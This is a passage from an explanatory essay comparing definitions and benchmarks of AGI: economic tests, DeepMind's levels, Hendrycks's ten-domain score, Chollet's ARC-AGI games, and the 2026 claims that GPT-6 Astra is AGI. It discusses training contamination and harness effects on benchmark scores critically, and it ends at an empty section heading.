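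Perfect scores on both benchmarks would still not meet the charter's definition. In a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so high scores would not mean that AI could take over whole digital professions. The Remote Labor Index leaves out teamwork and work done directly with clients, such as tutoring. GDPval leaves out tasks that need much tacit knowledge or communication between people, which are a large part of many office jobs.

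### Markets or minds

The main objection to the charter's definition is that it depends on the labour market as well as on what the machine can do. Wages reflect scarcity, bargaining power and licensing rules as well as how hard the work is, and the machine itself can change them. If competition from the machine pushed the accountants' pay in the invented town down to €20,000 and the programmers' to €30,000, their combined share of the wage bill would fall from 64% to 40%. Measured by wages, the machine would no longer be an AGI, although it could still do everything it did before.

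The reply is that policymakers are concerned with effects. A finance minister who relies on income tax needs to know whether machines can do the work people are paid for, but does not need to know whether the machines think. Laws on automated decisions are also based on effects.

I think the reply justifies asking the question, but it doesn't fix the problem with the charter's wording. "Outperform" describes what a system could do, but its effects depend on whether employers use it. Patwardhan and colleagues note that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, and they present GDPval as a way to measure what AI can do before it is widely adopted. A minister would also need figures on adoption.

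The problem of changing wages is easier to fix. The Remote Labor Index uses a fixed set of 240 projects, valued at what the freelancers charged, much as statisticians measure inflation by tracking the price of a fixed basket of goods. But a fixed set of tasks goes out of date. When electronic calculators replaced the people who did sums for a living, those people learned other jobs that the calculators could not do. Mazeika and colleagues argue that an AI able to do all of today's remote work, without having been tailored to those tasks, would probably have the general mental skills to learn tomorrow's jobs too. If so, a list of paid tasks is an indirect test of the skills that matter.

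## AGI defined by comparison with human abilities: levels and scores

Some researchers compare a machine's mental abilities directly with people's, without considering the labour market. In 2023 a group at Google DeepMind proposed a scale of levels. The group included Shane Legg, who had suggested the term AGI two decades earlier. In October 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors proposed a percentage score instead, with 100% meaning AGI.

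### DeepMind's levels

In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) started from nine existing ideas of AGI, including Gubrud's, Searle's strong AI and OpenAI's charter. They concluded that a definition should describe what a system can do, not how it does it, so an AGI need not be conscious or think like a person. They left out physical tasks but required "metacognitive" ones, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. Tests should use tasks that people value in real life, and a system that can do them should qualify even if nobody deploys it. They also wanted to define stages on the path to AGI instead of a single endpoint.

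Morris and colleagues classify AI systems in a grid by level of performance and by whether their scope is narrow or general. The examples date from 2023, and the researchers call their placement in the grid approximate.

| Level | Standard | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0: No AI** | None | Calculator software, compilers | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks online |
| **1: Emerging** | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
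| **2: Competent** | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, detectors of abusive comments; language models on some tasks | Not yet achieved |
| **3: Expert** | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | Not yet achieved |
| **4: Virtuoso** | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | Not yet achieved |
| **5: Superhuman** | Better than every human | The chess engine Stockfish; AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | Superintelligence, not yet achieved |

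The percentiles compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so a program that writes English is measured against people who are literate and fluent in English. A general system is rated at a level only if it meets that level's standard on most tasks. The language models of 2023 wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level, but they were unreliable at mathematics and facts, so Morris and colleagues rated them Emerging overall.

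The grid makes it easier to see when people disagree about whether AGI exists only because they have different levels in mind. Morris and colleagues assign Level 1 to Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim that AGI had already arrived, and Level 4 to the charter's definition. Level 2 fits many of the other definitions, including one of Legg's own.

But the grid doesn't specify which tasks count or how many of them make "most". Suppose testers choose ten tasks, and a system's percentiles on them, from best to worst, are 99, 99, 95, 92, 80, 60, 40, 20, 5 and 1. It reaches the 50th percentile on six tasks, so it is Competent if "most" means more than half. If "most" means nine out of ten, it is well below Competent, because its ninth-best result is at the 5th percentile. Morris and colleagues would accept a system that passes the majority of a benchmark's tasks, yet they also expect the required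 share to be very high, though probably below 100%. They don't propose a benchmark, but they want one that testers keep adding to, since nobody can list everything a general intelligence could do.

The choice of tasks also affects how well people would do. A typical adult reads a newspaper about as well as other literate adults, but she may never have written a program or a contract, so she would rank near the bottom among programmers and lawyers. If the list included enough professional skills, no one would be Competent at most of it.

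*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses ways of judging claims about AGI, credits Google DeepMind's scheme with making breadth explicit but finds that the link between percentiles and levels needs to be specified further. It also objects that the laboratory can change the levels or the choice of benchmarks at its own discretion, because no set procedure governs revisions. The latest revision, in which Morris and colleagues renamed Level 4 "Exceptional" in September 2025, is harmless. But Google DeepMind could have an interest in how the scale changes, since it may one day want to place its own models on it.

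### How broad is "general"?

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object that generality comes in degrees, whereas the grid has only two columns for it. (Gabriel also works at Google DeepMind.) They propose six grades:

- **G.0:** no ability in any domain
- **G.1:** one task, such as a single game
- **G.2:** a family of related tasks, such as board games
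- **G.3:** several domains that call on different mental abilities
- **G.4:** the majority of human cognitive domains
- **G.5:** all of them

AlphaGo is rated G.1 and a Waymo self-driving car is rated G.2, because the car has to plan routes, avoid obstacles and obey traffic law. Both would be classed as narrow in the DeepMind grid.

The objection is right about the columns but less so about the idea behind them. Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given standard, and a range can be wider or narrower. They ask, but don't answer, what share of tasks each level of generality should require. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's finer scale also has limits. They give G.3 to both ChatGPT-3.5 and the later Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, although they rate Claude higher on everything else they measure. Somebody would still have to list and count the human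 cognitive domains to decide whether a newer model has reached G.4.

### Ability and delegation

OpenAI's charter includes autonomy in its definition of AGI. Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale, because the people who build and use a system choose how much to let it do on its own.

| Role of the AI | Who does what | Example | Ability that makes the role likely |
|---|---|---|---|
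| **0: No AI** | The human does everything | Sketching with a pencil | None |
| **1: Tool** | The human controls the task and automates the dull parts | Checking grammar | Competent narrow AI |
| **2: Consultant** | The AI does substantial work, but only when asked | Summarising documents | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
| **3: Collaborator** | Both set goals and share the work as equals | Training against a chess program | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI |
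| **4: Expert** | The AI leads, and the human gives guidance or does parts of the task | Making scientific discoveries | Expert AGI |
| **5: Agent** | The AI acts fully on its own | A personal assistant (not yet possible in 2023) | Virtuoso AGI or superintelligence |

More capable AI makes it practical to delegate more, but people don't have to. Even if cars could drive themselves everywhere, learners and driving examiners would still need cars that a person drives.

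The last column shows when each role is likely to succeed, but people sometimes give a system a role before then. The lender that refused Marta, for example, relied entirely on a two-column formula with very little ability to decide her case.

Other researchers use "autonomy" to mean an ability. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define it as the capacity to act without external direction, and *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of methods for evaluating agents, uses a similar definition. Testers can measure this ability by seeing how long a system works unaided, but testing the system doesn't show how much its users actually delegate to it.

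### A score out of 100

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, set the standard at "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", which excludes physical skills and specialised professional know-how. They reject profit as a test because a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that would make human labour economically obsolete.

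To decide which abilities a well-educated adult has, they used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of research on mental tests. People who do well on one such test tend to do well on others, and the link is stronger between some tests than others. Psychologists use a statistical method called factor analysis to look for a small number of underlying abilities that would explain this pattern. The theory arranges these abilities in three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities, such as finding the rule behind a sequence, at the bottom. Most of the main intelligence tests that psychologists give to one person at a time now follow the theory, openly or implicitly.

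Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad domains and gave each of them 10% of the total.

| Domain (10 points each) | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Supply the missing letter in "do_r" | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in calculus | 4 | 10 |
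| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated rule for sorting cards | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Pick out the nonsense words in a short list and put them in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | Name a person introduced yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
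| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Many of the tasks come from tests that psychologists already give to people. The card-sorting task, for example, is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the person is told only whether each choice was right or wrong and must infer the rule. Other tasks involve mentally rotating shapes or watching for repeats in a stream of sounds and images. The retrieval domain also tests for made-up facts, which are more of a concern with language models than with most people. One question is about Napoleon's campaign in South Africa, which never happened.

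Hendrycks and colleagues specify kinds of task rather than a fixed set of questions, so graders can use the best tests available and reword questions that a company may have trained its model on. But two graders may give the same model different scores.

A score of 100% is also harder to reach than "well-educated" suggests. It requires high proficiency in every area tested, which a college degree doesn't guarantee. So a person could score well below 100% and still clearly be generally intelligent.

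In August 2026, the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 57% score is for a model that was a year old by then, and newer models may have a very different profile.

### Memory and workarounds

GPT-5 scored zero on all three parts of the storage domain: linking new pieces of information, remembering the gist of a story or an event, and recalling something word for word. A language model's internal settings normally stay fixed after training, so it can use the text in a conversation but doesn't retain it afterward. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia.

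Developers work around the problem by letting a model take in very long inputs, so that it rereads all of a company's code each time, or by letting it search a store of documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" because each uses one ability to cover for the lack of another. They argue that using long inputs is expensive and fails when a task depends on context built up over days or weeks.

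Hendrycks and colleagues disagree here with Morris and colleagues, who consider only the result. By that standard, an assistant that looks up a user's preferences in its notes every morning can remember them. Hendrycks and colleagues ask whether the system has the underlying ability. That seems a little strict, since people keep diaries and aren't considered less intelligent for it. But part of the dispute is factual, and researchers could settle that part with longer tests. If notes do stop working after a few weeks, a test that runs that long will show it under either scheme.

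### What an average hides

A total of 57% could describe a system that is middling at everything or one that is excellent at some things and helpless at others. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that only the first kind is on its way to being general, and he uses the generalised mean to separate them:

M_p = ((1/n) × sum of x_i^p)^(1/p)

Here n is the number of domains, x_i is the score in domain i, and p controls how much high scores can make up for low ones. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, or arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the scores. When p is −1, the formula gives the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. As p falls further, the result approaches the lowest score. Three invented systems, each tested in three domains, all have an arithmetic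 mean of 60.

| Scores | Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | Geometric mean (p = 0) | Harmonic mean (p = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 60, 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 100, 70, 10 | 60 | 41 | 24 |
| 100, 80, 0 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

The last system's geometric mean is the cube root of 100 × 80 × 0, which is 0. A single score of zero makes the geometric mean zero, however high the other scores are.

Rather than pick a single value of p, Fourati averages M_p over the whole range from −1 to 1. On this measure GPT-4 gets 7% and GPT-5 gets 24%. (His arithmetic mean for GPT-5 is 58%, one point above the published total.)

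When p is negative, the zero for memory would mean dividing by zero. To avoid this, Fourati replaces every zero with a tiny positive number, so he reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, although the true value is zero. The 16% depends on the number he chose, and a number a million times smaller would give about 4%. The overall 24% depends much less on this choice and would still be about 22% with true zeros.

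Fourati's measure is very sensitive to the memory score, though. If graders had given GPT-5 one point out of ten for storing memories, its arithmetic mean would have risen by one percentage point, but Fourati's measure would have roughly doubled, to about 49%. Since graders may reasonably disagree by a point, the 24% looks more precise than it is.

Fourati is strict because, he argues, mental abilities depend on each other. Reasoning needs working memory, for example, and lasting learning needs long-term memory, so a severe weakness in one ability limits the others. He also notes that his figures are close to the models' scores on two hard reasoning benchmarks, but this is weak support because percentages on unrelated scales can be close by chance.

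Under the strictest versions, a blind person would score zero on visual processing and so have a geometric mean of zero, although blindness plainly doesn't remove general intelligence. The result also depends on how finely testers divide the abilities, because with enough divisions almost everyone would score zero on something. GPT-5's 7 out of 10 for on-the-spot reasoning already includes a zero for the card-sorting task. When Fourati applies a weighted geometric mean within that domain, GPT-5's score there falls from 70% to 19%.

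Still, the ordinary average is too forgiving. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system with a total of 90% and no ability to store memories would be severely limited. With perfect scores on the other nine abilities, it would get less than 40% on Fourati's measure. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the ten scores along with the total, which avoids having to choose a value of p.

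### Do human tests measure the same thing in machines?

Repeating a list of digits has little practical use, but psychologists test it because people who do it well also tend to do well on other mental tasks. This pattern was found in people and may not hold for machines.

Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 full marks for writing but none for recognising letters, which children learn to do before they write essays. GPT-4 struggles with letters because it processes text in chunks that are usually longer than one letter. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but none for storing memories, whereas a person who had never been able to store memories could not have learned calculus. A low score therefore doesn't imply the same wider difficulties in a machine as in a person, and a high score may not imply the same wider competence, especially if the model saw similar questions in training.

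Morris and colleagues had warned in 2023 that researchers should check whether psychological tests suit computers before using them, because many may not measure what they are supposed to measure. Hendrycks and colleagues can point to studies which found that many of the abilities of AI systems rise with the amount of computing used to train them. If so, the abilities of machines may also go together to some extent. But that might only mean that larger models are better at most things, and it doesn't show that a machine's abilities divide into the same ten parts as a person's. (The theory has critics among psychologists too, and the sample questions are specific to English.)

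I think the individual scores are more useful than the total. The zero for storage means that GPT-5, by itself, could not recall a conversation from the day before, which anybody can check. Treating 57% as the share of the distance to AGI that GPT-5 had covered requires assuming, without much evidence, that the human list of abilities fits machines, that each domain matters equally, and that each further point is about as hard to gain as the last.

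A score for a skill doesn't show how much practice the skill took to learn. A person who learned to solve a puzzle in an afternoon and a machine that needed millions of examples could get the same score, so some researchers prefer to measure how efficiently a system learns.

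## AGI defined by learning new tasks: from universal intelligence to ARC-AGI-3

Shane Legg was trying to measure general intelligence long before he worked on DeepMind's levels. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which he wrote with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, condenses about 70 earlier definitions into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turns that phrase into a formula. The formula gives every agent a score but sets no threshold for AGI.

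### Universal intelligence

Υ(π) = sum, over every environment μ in E, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score.
- π is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, such as a game. It answers each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
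- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for each extra bit in its program. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to reward the use of Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58.

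Suppose that only two environments exist. In one, the agent presses either of two buttons, and only the left one pays. Its shortest program takes 3 bits, so its weight is 1/8. The other is chess, at 10 bits and a weight of 1/1,024. (Real programs would be much longer.)

| Agent | Reward from the buttons | Reward from chess | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chess program** | 0 | 1 | 1/1,024 = 0.001 |
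| **Simple learner** | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9/8 = 0.1125 |

The learner can't play chess, and it loses a tenth of the reward by pressing the wrong button before it settles on the left one. It still scores more than 100 times as much as the chess program. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a program that only keeps statistics on which actions have earned reward.

Nobody can calculate the exact score, because the sum has infinitely many terms and K is uncomputable. A programmer who finds a 500-bit program for an environment knows that K is at most 500. To prove that no shorter program works, she would have to know what every shorter program eventually produces, but some of them run forever and there is no general way to tell which. Legg and Hutter suggest testing agents on a random sample of environments instead. Legg and Joel Veness later worked on such a substitute in *An Approximation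 of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), where they acknowledge that the original measure is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

K also depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs. If that computer had a built-in instruction for chess, chess might take 3 bits and the buttons 10 bits. The chess program would then score 0.125 and the learner 0.0009, which reverses their ranking.

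Legg and Hutter knew about this problem but expected it to matter little for highly intelligent agents, as long as the reference machine was simple. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that an unlucky choice of machine can ruin the measure. One of their examples puts 99.9% of the weight on an environment in which the first action leads either to the maximum reward forever or to none, so every agent scores above 0.999 or below 0.001 depending on its first move. With another machine, an agent that does nothing gets almost the top score. These machines are contrived, but Leike and Hutter found no principled way to exclude them.

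### Chollet: skill can be bought

Legg and Hutter's formula scores an agent on what it achieves, regardless of where its ability came from. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued that the origin of the ability is what matters, because developers can "buy" as much skill as they like by building in knowledge or adding training data.

His example is a lookup table that compares each new situation with the ones it has stored and repeats the action recorded for the closest match. With unlimited recordings of a video game, the table could play that game superbly but do nothing else. A real case is OpenAI's program Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice. Within days of its public release, ordinary players had found ways to beat it reliably. It also played only a restricted version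 of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill "over a scope of tasks, with respect to priors, experience, and generalization difficulty". Priors are what a system knows at the start, experience is its practice, and generalisation difficulty is roughly how far the test departs from what it practised. If two people spend an hour learning an unfamiliar card game, the better player at the end has shown more intelligence, unless one of them had already been practising for a year. Skill at chess is good evidence of intelligence in a person because nobody is born knowing how to play, but a machine may have acquired that skill in a way that would not help it with any other task.

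Legg and Hutter's measure also favors fast learning, since an agent that explores for too long collects less reward. But an agent with the right moves built in collects even more, without penalty. Legg and Hutter reject judging intelligence relative to computing resources. They write that if a rat had human-level abilities, nobody would call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

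Chollet calls his definition useful but does not claim that it is the only valid one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence consists only of that. The doubt matters for AGI because a machine that could do every human job from the start, and never learned anything afterwards, would satisfy OpenAI's charter but show little intelligence by Chollet's definition.

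### Why a credit score has skill but hardly learns

The formula the lender used to refuse Marta shows skill, and is useful to the lender, if it separates likely defaulters from likely payers better than guesswork would. But it doesn't learn from use. After ten thousand more applications, its three numbers will still be −3.0, 0.8 and 1.5 unless an analyst fits it again. Chollet calls a fixed product like this a "skill program" and distinguishes it from the system that produced it.

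The software that fitted the formula does learn from records, so it has a little of the efficiency Chollet means. But it needs a large table of past borrowers, and a person has to choose the columns and decide what counts as a default. If the lender started insuring bicycles, the software could not use what it had learned from loans, and the analyst would have to start again with a table of thefts. A loan officer who moved to the insurance desk would already know a good deal about how people fill in forms and might be useful within a week.

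More loan records would make the score more accurate without changing any of this. That is not a defect in a credit score. Chollet agrees that skill is the right thing to measure when people want a system to do only one task.

### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Chollet also designed a test meant to be hard to prepare for. In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule and requires only knowledge that Chollet considers innate, such as the persistence of objects, the fact that some things pursue goals, and the basics of number and geometry.

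The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Scores improved little as language models grew larger, until developers trained models to reason before answering. OpenAI's o1 and o3 were the first to show this improvement, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the third version of the test. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded and which published the paper, has since verified scores on ARC-AGI-1 of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 97.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

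ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. Its puzzles combine several steps or rules and take a person about five minutes, compared with 30 seconds for the first version. The winner of that year's competition, which limits computing power, scored 24%. Frontier models have made enough progress on ARC-AGI-2 that the foundation now focuses mainly on the third version, and 2026 is the last year of the ARC-AGI-2 competition.

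Some of this progress may come from training on similar puzzles rather than from a better ability to learn new tasks. While solving a puzzle written as digits, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote that 3 was green and 6 was magenta. ARC puzzles use this colour code, but the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The foundation concluded that the model had probably been trained on a lot of ARC data. A developer can also have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the answers, and then train it on the successful reasoning. After millions of rounds, even secret puzzles are familiar to the model. The foundation believes that something like this has happened with both versions, intentionally or not.

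### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games. Before the launch, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explained that the games would also require players to explore, plan, remember and choose a goal, abilities that static puzzles hardly test. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and, depending on the game, can press one of five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The game waits for each move, so quick reactions don't help. Only moves count as actions, however long the player thinks.

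One game, tu93, is a kind of maze with guards and moving patrols. A new player knows none of this and has to press keys to find out what it controls and where it can go. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026 played tu93 in a run with programming tools. Astra first wrote a maze solver, then added combat rules and a model of the patrols' movements, and checked its predictions against what happened on the grid.

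The foundation tested each game on ten members of the public and considered only the games that at least two of them finished. So its report that humans can solve 100% of the games means that each game can be solved by some people, though a typical person might well fail several.

An AI's score for a level depends on how many actions it needs:

level score = (human baseline ÷ AI's actions)²

The baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed the level on their first encounter with the game. An AI that needs twice as many gets 25%, and one that needs five times as many gets 4%, at which point the foundation stops the run to save money. An AI that beats the baseline can get up to 115% for a level, but never more than 100% for a game. Later levels carry more weight because they are harder to pass by luck. In an invented game with five levels, an AI might do as follows:

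| Level | Weight | Human baseline | AI's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| **2** | 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% |
| **3** | 3 | 30 | 60 | 25% |
| **4** | 4 | 40 | Not completed | 0% |
| **5** | 5 | 50 | Not reached | 0% |

The game score is (1 × 100% + 2 × 25% + 3 × 25%) / 15, or 15%, although the AI finished three levels out of five. The final result is the average over all games.

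Only 25 of the 135 games are public. The foundation uses another 55, the semi-private set, to test commercial models and keeps the remaining 55 for its competition.

### From 0.50% to 99.9%

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the models at launch, with 0.50%, according to the foundation's revised scores of April 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.20% and xAI's Grok 4.20 0.10%. In five-level games, a system that matched people on every first level but completed no later ones would have scored 6.7%.

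In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% on its Provider Adapter harness. All these results come from the semi-private games.

The two harnesses differ in what a model keeps from one move to the next. On the Standard harness, it keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning, which ARC Prize can't read, and condenses the conversation when it gets long, a step called compaction.

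OpenAI had argued for the second arrangement before Astra came out, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which reported that retained reasoning and compaction had tripled the score of the company's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol solved all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now includes results from both harnesses.

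With Astra, the choice of harness mattered more than how much the model reasoned.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| **Max** | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| **Extra high** | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| **High** | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| **Medium** | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| **Low** | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| **None** | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher on the adapter with reasoning effort set to none than on the Standard harness at maximum effort. TNW also corrected its own earlier comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra got 62.7%, which is still eight times as high.

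The Standard harness is better for comparing companies, because every model plays under the same conditions. But the adapter seems closer to how the human players were tested, since they didn't forget their reasoning after each move. It also uses general features of OpenAI's product, unlike a harness written for particular games. One such harness, built at Duke University, raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game and left it at 0% in another.

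With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected people to stay more efficient even after machines could finish the games. But the 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while human testers cost roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

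Researchers and companies have since published more results, but most are for the 25 public games. *Schema* (September 2026), which has an agent write programs that describe each game's rules, and *VISTA* (October 2026), which gives models a visual harness, both use these games. Strands Agents, which makes software for building AI agents, reports 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 in its own harness, presumably also on the public games, because the foundation doesn't release the others for general use. The foundation refuses to put public-game scores on its official leaderboard. The public games are easier, developers can study them in advance, and a program that replays human moves gets 100%.

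Part of the games' difficulty may be visual and spatial. *DiG-bench* (2026) rebuilt five of the public games with short strings of text instead of grids, and people lost their efficiency advantage. However, five games are a small sample, and some of the puzzles were too spatial to translate exactly. The foundation also has evidence against this explanation, since the same models could solve some games in the original format once given the right strategy.

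### Necessary, sufficient or neither?

ARC Prize would call a system an AGI if it could learn everything people can learn, at least as efficiently as they do. The foundation believes that a future AGI should be able to solve ARC-AGI-3 on the Standard harness, which Astra hasn't yet done. But it warned when it launched the benchmark that saturating it would not prove that a system is AGI. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, although OpenAI's president has said he thinks it is.

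There are strong reasons to doubt that doing well on ARC-AGI-3 would be enough to show AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike much of life, and they cover only a small part of what people can learn. Chollet's own argument also applies to them, because a developer could train a model on thousands of similar games and the score alone wouldn't reveal it. Chollet's definition takes account of both a model's earlier training and the actions it takes inside a game. ARC-AGI-3 counts only the actions, so a model that needs few moves may have had an enormous amount of earlier practice.

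Whether AGI requires passing ARC-AGI-3 depends on the definition. OpenAI's charter doesn't require a system to learn games quickly, so a machine could fail the test and still meet the charter's definition by outperforming people at most paid work. If AGI means learning as efficiently as people do, failure is stronger evidence against a system, because ordinary people picked up most of these games within minutes. Even then, a poor score on the Standard harness may only show that a model takes poor notes, and most of the human testers could not have met a requirement for a near-perfect score.

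Low scores also need careful interpretation, because the foundation designs its tests to be easy for people and hard for AI. A score of 0.50% on such tasks didn't mean that the models of March 2026 were 0.5% of the way to AGI. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compares Astra with many proposed tests and notes that none of them is generally accepted.

The foundation calls the gap between AI and human-level intelligence a moving target, and it is already considering how to test open-ended innovation. If Chollet is right that practice can produce skill, a test becomes a weaker measure of learning once developers know what to practise, so researchers need to keep writing new ones. This would answer a critic who complained that the standard changes whenever a model gets close to meeting it.

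## GPT-6 Astra: one model judged by several definitions

In 2026, the chief executive of Nvidia and the president of OpenAI both said that AGI already existed. Nvidia sells the chips that OpenAI uses to train the models it sells, so both companies profit if customers believe the claim. That doesn't make the claim false, but neither man proposed a test of his own, so anyone who wants to check it has to supply one.

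### What Jensen Huang and Greg Brockman said

Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, made the claim in March on Lex Fridman's podcast. Fridman had suggested that an AI would count as AGI if it could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion, a measure that Fortune (2026) called very unusual. "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI," Huang answered, as quoted by Geo News (2026). He then described something more modest in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, an agent that creates a digital influencer or a social app that is an instant success but fades after a couple of months. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at "zero percent".

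One such success would be weak evidence of ability if enough agents were trying. Suppose 100,000 agents each launch an app, and each has a 1 in 50,000 chance of a hit. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 1/50,000)^100,000, or about 86%, although any particular agent will almost certainly fail. Building Nvidia took good decisions year after year, which is hard to do by luck, so Huang took back much of his claim when he added the caveat.

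On an earnings call in August, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang called the AGI milestone senseless and said that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks, according to TechSpot. AI that is general only for certain tasks seems much like narrow AI. On 6 September, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". He credited Astra, which OpenAI had trained on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, according to *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026). *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (The Next Web, 2026) adds that he promised 400,000 more chips, and that on the same day OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns.

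Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was less definite. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that at the press briefing for Astra, he said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Asked whether Astra could mark AGI's arrival, he said, "I think it might be about this model."

Brockman was vaguer still in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the release. He said that "we're into the AGI era now", but that the model that crosses most people's threshold for AGI might be the previous one, Astra or the next one. He said OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise, but AGI had turned out to be "almost this blurry thing".

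The interviewer suggested that AGI might require a model that keeps learning after training. Brockman replied that where a system stores its memories, inside the model or in a scratchpad of written notes, is a detail as long as it can learn from people and adapt to their needs. Morris and colleagues would agree, since they judge only results, but Hendrycks and colleagues would call the scratchpad a workaround. Astra's results are slight evidence against Brockman's view, because it did much worse on ARC-AGI-3 with only its written notes than when it also kept its hidden reasoning.

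OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

### Astra against the definitions

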